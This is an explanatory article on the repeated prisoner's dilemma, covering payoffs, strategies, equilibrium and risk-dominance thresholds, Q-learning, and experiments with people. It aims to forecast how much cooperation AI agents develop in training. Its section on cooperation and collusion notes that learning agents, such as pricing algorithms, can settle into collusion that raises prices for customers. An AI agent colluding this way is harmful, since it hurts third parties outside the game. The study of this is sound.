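# The shadow of the future in training and cooperation among AI agents

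## Repeated dilemmas and agents that learn

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. If the same two players expect to meet again, cooperating can become the better choice, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. Game theorists call the influence of expected later rounds on present choices the shadow of the future. The political scientist Axelrod (2000) describes it as the basis for cooperation "even among egoists", and Dutra credits Axelrod's 1984 work with the practical advice to enlarge it.

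In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play the game now called the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists to understand.

Two computer programs that adjust their behaviour according to reward can now play the game against each other, facing the same incentives as Flood and Dresher's colleagues did. Whoever trains them chooses the payoffs, the length of the game and the learning method, so it makes sense to ask in advance how much cooperation a training run is likely to produce.

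### The stage game

The stage game is the single round that the players repeat. Its four payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. A fairly standard set of values is T = 50, P = 25, S = 12, and R at one of three levels.

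| A player's payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 32, 40 or 48 | S = 12 |
| Player defects | T = 50 | P = 25 |

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University students play with these payoffs. Each point was worth $0.006, so when R = 40, a round of mutual cooperation earned each student 24 cents. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) had pairs of learning algorithms play with the same payoffs, and ran new sessions with 240 people to fill gaps in the human data. Because the people and the algorithms faced the same payoffs, researchers can compare their behaviour directly.

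When R = 40 and the game lasts one round, a player who defects gets 50 points instead of 40 if the other cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the other defects. Defecting scores higher either way, so two players who care only about their own points and will never meet again both defect. They get 25 points each, when they could have had 40 each by cooperating.

If a second round is added, and the other player starts by cooperating and answers defection with defection, then defecting in both rounds earns 50 and then 25, for a total of 75, while cooperating in both earns 80. Defecting gains 10 points in the first round but loses 15 in the second. With R = 48, cooperation leads by much more, 96 to 75. With R = 32, it trails 64 to 75 after two rounds, and steady cooperation earns more only if the game lasts at least four rounds, when the totals are 128 and 125.

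If both players know that the second round is the last, a player does best by cooperating first and then defecting, for 40 + 50 = 90. The other player can work this out too, and once both expect defection in the last round, neither has a reason to cooperate in the first. The same argument works backwards from the last round in a game of any known length, including Flood and Dresher's hundred rounds. It fails when the players do not know which round will be the last. The four payoffs then determine how likely another round must be to sustain cooperation, through formulas short enough to work by hand.

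Many studies also require 2R to exceed T + S, so that two players earn more by cooperating throughout than by taking turns exploiting each other. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) include this condition in their survey of the human experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. With the payoffs above, T + S is 62, so taking turns earns each player an average of 31 a round, just below the R = 32 that each earns from cooperating.

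### What a strategy prescribes

A strategy in a repeated game is a rule for what to do after every possible history. Four strategies come up often, and each depends only on the outcome of the previous round. A round has four possible outcomes, so each strategy fits in one row of a table (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| Strategy | First round | After both cooperated | After player cooperated, other defected | After player defected, other cooperated | After both defected |
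|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

The grim trigger row shows the one-round-memory version used by Kasberger and colleagues, in which a player cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. In the textbook version, a player cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. The two versions behave the same as long as nobody makes a mistake, because after one defection the players never both cooperate again. They can differ when a program sometimes tries random moves. If both players happen to cooperate in the same round after a defection, the one-round-memory version starts cooperating again, while the textbook version keeps defecting.

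The rules also differ in how they recover from a slip. Suppose two players have been cooperating and one defects once by accident:

- Under grim trigger on both sides, cooperation ends.
- Two tit-for-tat players fall into an echo, each in turn punishing the other's last punishment, until another accident breaks the pattern.
- Two players using win-stay, lose-shift both defect in the next round, because their last moves differed, and then both return to cooperation, because their last moves matched.

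That forgiveness makes win-stay, lose-shift easier to exploit. Against an opponent who always defects, a player using tit-for-tat or grim trigger earns 12 in the first round and 25 in every later round. A player using win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation after every round of mutual defection, and so alternates between earning 12 and 25 for as long as the game lasts.

A long future makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every continuation probability, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Patient players also have cooperative equilibria, and theory alone does not determine which equilibrium a pair will reach, so forecasts depend heavily on experiments.

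### Random endings and discounted payoffs

Experimenters can't run an infinite game in a laboratory, so they usually use a random ending, which Roth and Murnighan introduced in 1978. After each round, the same two players go on to another with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability, and everyone knows its value. The expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or two rounds at δ = 0.5 and four at δ = 0.75. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, games at these values averaged 1.96 and 4.42 rounds. One game of this kind, from first round to last, is called a supergame.

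Machine learning usually handles the future differently, by multiplying each reward by a constant discount factor, γ, once for every round of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 40 counts as 36 now if it comes in the next round, and as 32.4 if it comes in the round after that.

For a player who cares only about the average total, the two arrangements come to the same thing. Call the payoffs in successive rounds x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Under a random ending the first round certainly happens, the second happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², so the expected total is

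x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …

Under discounting every round happens, but the later ones count for less, and the total is

x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …

The sums are identical when δ = γ. If both are 0.75, mutual cooperation at R = 40 is worth 40/(1 − 0.75) = 160 points in either game.

The phrase "cares only about the average total" assumes risk neutrality. A risk-averse player values an extra point less when the total is already high, so a small chance of a very long game is worth less to that player than the points it adds to the average. In *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2012) suggest avoiding this problem by paying players only for the last round. Round t is the last with probability δ^(t−1) × (1 − δ), so each round still has a weight proportional to δ^(t−1), and no earnings accumulate to distort the player's choice. Their experiments with the repeated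 prisoner's dilemma supported the theoretical predictions.

People do not treat random endings and shrinking payoffs quite alike, however. In *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) held the discount factor at 0.75 and compared a plain random ending with a version that had four certain rounds of shrinking payoffs, then a random ending. The second version lasts seven rounds on average instead of four, but a risk-neutral player should treat them the same. Cooperation was highest under the plain random ending, and with discounting more people always defected and fewer used grim trigger. A human cooperation rate measured at δ = 0.75 is therefore a rougher guide to a program trained with γ = 0.75 than the algebra suggests.

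### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that have brought higher rewards. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, is one of the simplest such methods. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that it finds the best course of action in a world with fixed rules, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and adjusts its reward estimates in suitably shrinking steps.

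The agent keeps a table of estimates, the Q-values. Each entry is the agent's current guess at the long-run worth of one action in one situation. In the repeated dilemma, an agent that remembers one round has four situations (the four possible outcomes of that round) and two actions, so the table has eight entries. After each round the agent revises only the entry for the move it just made. It shifts the old estimate part of the way towards a new figure, which is the payoff just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the situation that has now arisen. As a formula:

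new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a the action taken, r the payoff and s′ the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The discount factor γ multiplies the estimated value of everything after this round, and the future enters the calculation only through this term.

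Suppose R = 40, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.15 (the baseline value used by Kasberger and colleagues). Both agents cooperated in the last round, and our agent's table holds 300 for both cooperating again and defecting. The best value it holds after defecting on a cooperator is 250, the value of permanent mutual defection, 25/(1 − 0.9).

- If the agent cooperates and the other does too, the new figure is 40 + 0.9 × 300 = 310, and the entry for cooperating becomes 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × 310 = 301.5.
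- If it defects on a cooperator instead, the new figure is 50 + 0.9 × 250 = 275, and the entry for defecting becomes 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × 275 = 296.25.

One trial of each action is enough to rank cooperation above defection. If γ is 0, the new figures are 40 for cooperation and 50 for defection, so defection ranks higher.

The table does not describe the other player. Retaliation appears only as a low value, 250, in the situation that follows a defection. If the partner kept cooperating after being exploited, that value would rise with experience until defection was valued above cooperation. This is called independent learning, because each agent trains on its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment. The 1992 proof does not cover these agents, because a partner that is still learning keeps changing how that environment behaves.

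The agent must also try actions that look inferior to learn their value. With probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. Kasberger and colleagues let ε decay towards zero over training and then measured the behaviour the agents had settled on.

Q-learning agents can cooperate without retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) studies agents that cannot punish defection because they have no memory of past play. When the gains from cooperation are large, these agents cycle irregularly between cooperation and defection. They cooperate for a while, until their estimate of cooperation's value drops below their estimate for defection. Both then defect, the estimate for defection falls almost at once, and they return to cooperating. A high cooperation rate alone is therefore weak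 evidence that the shadow of the future is causing the cooperation.

Reinforcement learning of a language model differs from all this in two ways that matter for a forecast. First, training directly adjusts the probabilities that the model assigns to possible pieces of text, including the text that states its move, usually without a table of values. It raises the probabilities of outputs that earned more reward than usual, so later rounds influence a move only if their rewards count towards that move's score. Second, training on rewards starts from habits the model has already learned from a vast body of human writing, some of it about this game, whereas a Q-learning agent starts with little more than arbitrary numbers in a table. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models cooperated at high rates, mostly by cooperating unconditionally or playing tit-for-tat,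 but responded little to the continuation probability or to R. In the same review, GPT-4, a model from 2023, tended not to forgive a single defection.

### Cooperation and collusion

In the prisoner's dilemma, "cooperation" is only the name of a move and doesn't imply praise. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank, and a prosecutor tempts each to confess. If the two cooperate, both stay silent, which weakens the prosecutor's case.

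Fréchette and Yuksel list natural resource extraction, public goods provision and competition between firms among the dilemma's real counterparts. Suppose two fishing crews share a lake, and cooperating means taking a modest catch. Each crew gets 40 points instead of the 25 from mutual defection, and the extra 15 come from a healthier stock of fish. Now suppose two shops sell the same product, and cooperating means charging a high price. The extra 15 points then come from customers, who pay more. The payoffs, the strategies and the effect of a longer future are the same in both cases. People welcome cooperation between the crews but call it collusion between the shops, because the shops' customers bear the cost and are not players in the game.

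Research papers often use "collusion" and "cooperation" interchangeably. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), for example, reports the percentage of runs that achieve cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues define collusion more strictly, as cooperation in which punishment deters deviations. The memoryless cycles in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* would not meet that definition, despite the paper's title. A customer facing the high price loses the same amount either way, but an authority that wants to break the pattern would need to know whether punishment sustains it, since in the memoryless case there is no punishment to remove.

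## Calculating how much future a game requires

Four formulas give the amount of future a prisoner's dilemma requires, each for a different question. In each, δ is the total weight a player puts on the next round, whether it comes from a random ending, discounting or both. The values in the table are for T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Formula | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
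|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium threshold | How high must δ be before two grim-trigger players have no reason to defect? | (T − R)/(T − P) | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Risk-dominance threshold | How high must δ be before grim trigger pays for a player who thinks the other equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect? | (T + P − R − S)/(T − S) | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Basin size, at δ = 0.75 | How confident must a player be that the other uses grim trigger before it pays to do the same? | (P − S)/[(R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − P) + (P − S)] | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
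| Win-stay, lose-shift threshold | How high must δ be before two players using win-stay, lose-shift have no reason to defect? | (T − R)/(R − P) | 2.57 (never) | 0.67 | 0.09 |

### The equilibrium threshold

Take two players who both use grim trigger and have cooperated so far. One who keeps cooperating earns R in this round and in every later one, which is worth R/(1 − δ). One who defects earns T once and then P for the rest of the game, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

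R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With R = 40, the threshold is 10/25 = 0.40. Checking one round is enough, because the expected future is the same in every round. Players also have no reason to abandon the punishment once it has started, since cooperating against permanent defection earns 12 points instead of 25.

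The condition can also be expressed as a number of rounds. After the current round, the players expect δ/(1 − δ) more. Defecting gains a player T − R now and loses R − P in each later round, so cooperation requires at least (T − R)/(R − P) expected further rounds. With R = 40, defecting gains 10 points and then loses 15 a round, so two thirds of an expected further round is enough. With R = 32, defecting gains 18 points and then loses only 7 a round, so cooperation requires 2.57 expected further rounds.

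No strategy can punish more harshly than grim trigger, because a player can always secure 25 points a round by defecting. So when δ is below the threshold, no threat can make steady mutual cooperation an equilibrium. At δ = 0.5, this rules out such an equilibrium for R = 32 but not for R = 40 or 48.

Multiplying every payoff by ten, or adding 100 to each, leaves all four quantities unchanged, because they depend only on ratios of differences between payoffs. Dal Bó and Fréchette use this to compare experiments that paid people on different scales. They reduce each game to two numbers, the gain from defecting on a cooperator and the loss from cooperating with a defector, each divided by R − P. The gain becomes (T − R)/(R − P), which is the number of further rounds just calculated.

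### Many equilibria above the threshold

When R = 40 and δ = 0.75, well above the threshold of 0.40, the game has other equilibria besides mutual grim trigger and permanent defection. For example, two players can cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, switching to permanent defection if anyone breaks the pattern. This is an equilibrium because, in an odd round, keeping to the pattern is worth about 134 points from then on, while breaking it is worth 125.

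The folk theorem generalises the example. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any pair of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided that some pattern of play produces those payoffs and each player gets more than it could guarantee itself (here 25 points a round). The averages can be unequal. For example, if the players repeat a cycle of two rounds of mutual cooperation and one round in which the first player exploits the second, they average 43.3 and 30.7 points a round.

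The economist Jean Tirole, whom Dal Bó and Fréchette quote, called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches" in 1988. Economists have often dealt with it by assuming that players settle on an equilibrium where no other outcome would be better for both of them. People in experiments often fail to do so, and the assumption doesn't explain how two strangers would reach such an equilibrium. It is no easier to justify for programs. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that Q-learning agents also have several equilibria available, and that which one they reach depends on the path learning takes.

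### Doubt about the other player

The equilibrium threshold does not depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, because in a cooperative equilibrium each player is certain the other will cooperate and nobody receives S. A player who is unsure has to take S into account. In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Spagnolo and Blonski object that standard models of collusion ignore this payoff, and they find that cooperation is often implausible once it is included.

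To see what doubt does, restrict both players to two strategies, grim trigger and always defect. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, a player can expect these totals over the whole game:

| Player's strategy | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 160 | 87 |
| Always defect | 125 | 100 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so the repeated dilemma is now a coordination problem. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to choose in such cases. A strategy is risk-dominant if it does better against an opponent who is equally likely to play either one. Grim trigger averages 123.5 here and always defect averages 112.5, so grim trigger is risk-dominant. With R = 32, the 160 in the table falls to 128 and grim trigger averages only 107.5. Cooperation is still an equilibrium in that game, but a player who thinks the opponent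 is equally likely to play either strategy does better by defecting.

In symbols, grim trigger has the higher average when

R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ)

The two δP/(1 − δ) terms cancel, leaving (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S. Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S)

The losses from later punishment must now cover the loss from being exploited, P − S, as well as the temptation, T − R. When R = 40, these add up to 13 + 10 = 23 points. Punishment takes away 15 points a round, so covering them takes about 1.5 further rounds, compared with two thirds of a round when there is no doubt about the other player. The gap between the thresholds comes entirely from P − S. If S rose to 25, both thresholds would be 0.40. If S fell to −100, the equilibrium threshold would stay at 0.40 and the risk-dominance threshold would rise to 0.90.

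Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the same threshold from a set of axioms, which Breitmoser (2013) summarises in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*. Rescaling the payoffs must not change the answer, cooperation must not fall as δ rises, and it must disappear as S falls without limit. The condition for cooperation must also be a sum of separate terms for R − P, T − R and P − S, with equal weight on the last two. Equal weight is the most debatable requirement, because a player who is nearly sure that the other will cooperate has good reason to care about the temptation to defect (T − R) but very little to care about being exploited (P − S).

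### The basin size

The basin size allows for any degree of confidence. Let p be the probability that the other player uses grim trigger, with always defect as the only alternative. If the other does use it, choosing grim trigger instead of always defect gains

(R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − P)

which is 160 − 125 = 35 points when R = 40 and δ = 0.75. If the other always defects, choosing grim trigger loses P − S = 13 points, all in the first round. The player is indifferent when 35p = 13(1 − p), so p = 13/48 = 0.27. Below that level of confidence it is better to always defect. The general formula is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

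For R = 32 the gain is only 3 points, and the basin size is 13/16 = 0.81. For R = 48 the gain is 67, and the basin size is 13/80 = 0.16.

The basin size is 1 at the equilibrium threshold, where the gain from mutual grim trigger is zero, and Dal Bó and Fréchette set it to 1 for every δ below that. Above the threshold, it falls as δ rises, because a longer future increases the gain while the loss stays at 13 points. It reaches one half at the risk-dominance threshold. With R = 32, raising δ from 0.75 to 0.9 increases the gain from 3 points to 45 and reduces the basin size from 0.81 to 0.22.

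The thresholds only sort games into those that pass and those that fail, whereas the basin size also ranks the games that pass. That ranking helps with forecasts, because people cooperate more often as the basin shrinks below one half. A Q-learning agent has no belief about its partner, so the basin size can't be the level of confidence it needs to cooperate. It may still indicate how easily being exploited early on could tip the agent's learning towards defection. Kasberger and colleagues do find that Q-learning agents cooperate less than people particularly where cooperation is risky.

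### When the punishment lasts one round

Grim trigger can support cooperation at a lower δ than any other strategy, but learning agents may settle on something more forgiving. Under win-stay, lose-shift, cooperation resumes after one round of mutual defection, so only two rounds need comparing:

R + δR ≥ T + δP, so δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

This is the same ratio that gave the number of further rounds players had to expect under grim trigger. Here the punishment lasts only one round, and that round occurs with probability δ, so δ must be at least as large as the ratio.

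When R = 32, win-stay, lose-shift cannot be an equilibrium, because defecting gains 18 points and the punishment takes away only 7, even if another round is certain. A player who always defects against win-stay, lose-shift earns 50 and 25 in alternate rounds, an average of 37.5. Win-stay, lose-shift can be an equilibrium at some δ only if R is above 37.5.

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all sixteen deterministic strategies that depend only on the last round. Only three were best replies to themselves after all four possible outcomes of that round over a range of discount factors: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay lose-shift.

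Tit-for-tat fails because it prescribes different moves in two situations with the same future payoffs. Suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat and is about to cooperate. A player can cooperate from now on and earn R in every round, or defect and begin an alternation between T and S. Tit-for-tat prescribes cooperating if both players cooperated in the previous round, but defecting if only the other player defected. Both moves can be best only if the two options are worth exactly the same amount. Two tit-for-tat players who never make a mistake can still cooperate indefinitely, but a learner that explores will encounter all four possible outcomes of the previous round.

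### Testing the two-strategy assumption

The basin size assumes that the other player uses either grim trigger or always defect. Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat doesn't change the basin size, because the four totals in the table stay the same. Replacing it with win-stay, lose-shift raises the basin size at δ = 0.75 from 0.27 to 0.91 for R = 40, and from 0.16 to 0.46 for R = 48. The increase occurs because the 13-point loss against an opponent who always defects recurs in every second round, and because the punishment for defecting is milder.

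The risk-dominance threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is (T + P − R − S)/(R − P), which is 0.65 in the game with R = 48 and more than 1 in the other two games. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) derives a boundary for learners that never stop exploring. This boundary approaches the same expression as the exploration rate goes to zero.

Adding a third strategy can also change the result. Suppose R = 40 and δ = 0.75, and a player is certain that the other will start by cooperating but cannot tell whether the other uses grim trigger or cooperates unconditionally. Always defecting earns 125 against grim trigger and 200 against the unconditional cooperator, while using grim trigger earns 160 against either. If the two are equally likely, always defecting earns an average of 162.5, which is more than the 160 from grim trigger. So a player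 can be certain of the other's initial cooperation, far above the 0.27 probability that the basin size requires, and still do better by defecting, because cooperation depends on the expectation that the other will retaliate.

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) argues that grim trigger is the best case for cooperation because it can support full cooperation, has the harshest punishment, and limits the loss from a failed attempt to cooperate to one round. If so, a large basin is strong evidence against cooperation, but a small one is weaker evidence for it, since the players may use a riskier strategy.

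Two results support the risk-dominance threshold without relying on grim trigger. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners’ other Dilemma*, compare cooperative equilibria one at a time with permanent defection and arrive at the same threshold as the axioms. Breitmoser shows that a different kind of equilibrium, robust to small random changes in the payoffs and to lapses of memory, also first appears at this threshold. In this equilibrium, which Breitmoser calls Semi-Grim, players usually cooperate after mutual cooperation and rarely after mutual defection. If only one player cooperated in the previous round, both cooperate with the same intermediate probability.

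When chance sometimes changes the players' intended moves, the choice of cooperative strategy matters again. An earlier experiment with such random changes found no sign that the risk dominance of tit-for-tat determined cooperation. In *It's Payback time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed its data using a similar strategy that, unlike tit-for-tat, can be sustained in equilibrium. They argue that whether risk dominance appears to determine cooperation depends on which of the two strategies is compared with always defect.

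### More than two players

Each additional player is one more who might defect. Boczoń and colleagues extend the basin size to games in which cooperation succeeds only if everyone cooperates. A player then needs to know the probability Q that all the others use grim trigger. The two-player formula gives the critical value of Q, which we then convert into confidence in each individual.

If each of the N − 1 other players independently uses grim trigger with probability p, then Q = p^(N−1), and the basin size is the (N − 1)th root of the two-player value. If their choices are perfectly correlated, so that they all cooperate or all defect, then Q = p and the number of players has no effect.

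If "the other cooperates" becomes "all the others cooperate" in the game with R = 40, the independent basin size at δ = 0.75 rises from 0.27 with two players to 0.52 with three and 0.65 with four.

Boczoń and colleagues tested the two versions with 252 students at the University of Pittsburgh, at δ = 0.75. Mutual cooperation paid each student $20 and mutual defection $11. Cooperating cost a student either $9 or $1 in the current round, whatever the others did. The researchers chose group sizes for which the two versions would give different predictions. The last column of the table gives the cooperation rate after the first round, once the students had experience of the game.

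| Players | Cost of cooperating | Basin size if correlated | Basin size if independent | Cooperation after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 1% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 41% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 19% |

The independent version fits the results much better. Going from two players to four at the same cost almost eliminated cooperation, but when the cost was also cut, cooperation stayed near its two-player level. The version fits first-round choices less well. In groups of four with the $1 cost, 79% of first moves were cooperative, compared with 50% in pairs with the $9 cost, although the independent basin size is the same. Students were apparently more willing to try cooperating when it cost little, even where the attempt was likely to fail. Copies of a single trained program might come closer to the correlated case than students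 do, because they share learned behaviour.

So far, this section has covered players who cannot resolve their doubts about each other by talking. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, argues that the equilibrium threshold applies when communication removes all doubt, the risk-dominance threshold when players cannot communicate, and a new threshold when communication only reduces doubt. But people can depart from the theory even when they know the other player's strategy. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told people that their opponent was a computer using grim trigger, and only 1–3% made every choice as the theory predicts.

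Free conversation had a much stronger effect in the groups of four facing the $9 cost. When Boczoń and colleagues let these groups exchange messages before play, first-round cooperation rose from almost nothing to 95%. The effect disappeared when the researchers lowered δ to 0.5, exactly the equilibrium threshold for that game.

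## Reading a forecast from experiments with people

The thresholds and the basin size rank games by how well they support cooperation, but only experiments can show what share of players will cooperate. Economists have now tested enough combinations of payoffs and δ that anyone can roughly estimate how people would play a new game.

### Random endings and fixed lengths

People might cooperate more at a high δ simply because the game is longer. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested this by comparing games that ended at random with fixed-length games that matched their expected number of rounds. The participants were 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round to decide whether the game went on, with δ at 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In the other half, the students knew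 they would play exactly one, two or four rounds. Nobody met the same partner twice. The table gives cooperation rates from the fourth supergame onwards.

| Expected rounds | Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random (δ = 0) | 9% | | | |
| 1 | Known | 10% | | | |
| 2 | Random (δ = 0.5) | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | Known | 13% | 7% | | |
| 4 | Random (δ = 0.75) | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
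| 4 | Known | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

In the fourth round, 35% of students cooperated if the game might continue, but only 11% did if they knew that round was the last, which is about the rate in a one-round game. Students also cooperated less from the start when they knew in advance which round would be last. They did not seem to overestimate how long the games of random length would last. When Dal Bó asked people in a separate experiment to estimate this, 93% gave the correct number or a lower one.

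The sessions also tested the equilibrium threshold. Some students played with R = 65 and P = 35, and others with R = 75 and P = 45, while T was 100 and S was 10 for everyone. The thresholds are 0.54 and 0.45, so at δ = 0.5 mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the game with R = 75. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds in that game and in 3% of rounds in the other. A modest change in payoffs therefore had a large effect when it moved the threshold below δ. Even so, 19% is low for a game with a cooperative equilibrium. The game's risk-dominance threshold is 0.67, well above the students' δ.

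### How experience changes behaviour

When Roth and Murnighan introduced random endings in 1978, the effect of δ looked weak. First-round cooperation rose only from 19% at δ = 0.105 to 36% at δ = 0.895. Their participants played just one supergame at each δ, against a programmed opponent whose strategy they did not know.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment gave students much more practice. Each student played between 23 and 77 supergames with the same payoffs and δ, usually changing partners after each one. The table gives first-round cooperation, with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 as before.

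| R | δ | Basin size | First supergame | Average over all supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 1 | 34% | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

Beginners' choices were only weakly related to the basin size. With R = 40, they even cooperated more at δ = 0.5 than at δ = 0.75. Over whole sessions, cooperation rose as the basin shrank, except that one pair of games was out of order.

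Whether cooperation rose or fell with experience depended on the game. Where mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium, the first-round cooperation rate fell from 29% in the first ten rounds of a session to 6% after 110 rounds. The rate fell from 31% to 22% where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and rose from 47% to 71% where it was risk-dominant.

Sessions varied widely around these averages. Cooperation was risk-dominant in nine sessions, but in three of them students cooperated less in the last supergame than in the first. Chance pairings may partly explain this. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, students were 34 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. A few uncooperative partners early on could therefore push a whole group towards defection.

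Risk dominance did not guarantee high cooperation in the long run either. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated sessions of 1,000 supergames. With R = 48 and δ = 0.5, simulated cooperation stayed around 40%, even though cooperating was risk-dominant.

The researchers also estimated which strategies experienced students used. Always defect and tit-for-tat accounted for about 80% of play. The share using always defect ranged from 92% in the least favourable game to zero in the most favourable. Win-stay, lose-shift never exceeded 2%, so we can learn almost nothing from the human data about how often players would cooperate if that strategy were common.

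### The pooled evidence

For their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, which covered 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They sorted the games by the two thresholds and compared first-round cooperation at three levels of experience.

| Type of game | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
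| Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The central finding is that when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperate about as rarely as they do in one-round games. Cooperation becomes common only when it is still the better choice for a player who doubts that the other will cooperate, which requires defection's basin of attraction to be well below one half.

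Two of the games illustrate this. Both have δ = 0.875, and cooperation is risk-dominant in both. In the first, the loss from being exploited is a third of the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (R − P), and the basin size is 0.05. By the seventh supergame, 86% of participants opened with cooperation. In the second, the loss is three and a half times R − P, the basin size is 0.35, and about a third of participants opened with cooperation by the same stage. Across all the risk-dominant games, a basin smaller by 0.1 was associated with about 11 percentage points more cooperation by the fifteenth supergame. Where cooperation was not risk-dominant, basin size had no clear effect by then.

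Experience also mattered in the pooled data, which Dal Bó and Fréchette used to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have found with experienced participants. They estimate that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first supergame and by 61 in the fifteenth. Agents usually train for far more than fifteen supergames, so the rates for experienced people are the natural starting point for a forecast.

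One weakness of the survey is that 73% of its participants came from papers co-written by at least one of its two authors, although the main results also hold in the other researchers' data. The number of participants also falls to 1,030 by the fifteenth supergame. The basin size and the margin by which δ exceeds the risk-dominance threshold are so closely correlated (−0.92) that the data cannot show which predicts cooperation better.

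### When players know the last round

In theory, a known last round should eliminate cooperation from the start. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with games of four or eight rounds, which most students played 30 times. Mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39. Defecting against a cooperator (T) paid 87 in the difficult version and 63 in the easy one, while the cooperator received 5 or 22 respectively (S).

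The basin size can also be calculated for these games by replacing 1/(1 − δ) in the formula with the number of rounds. It still measures the risk of trying to cooperate, but it no longer describes an equilibrium, because a player always does better by defecting in the last round.

| Version | Rounds | Basin size | First-round cooperation, supergames 1–15 | First-round cooperation, supergames 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, supergames 16–30 |
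|---|---|---|---|---|---|
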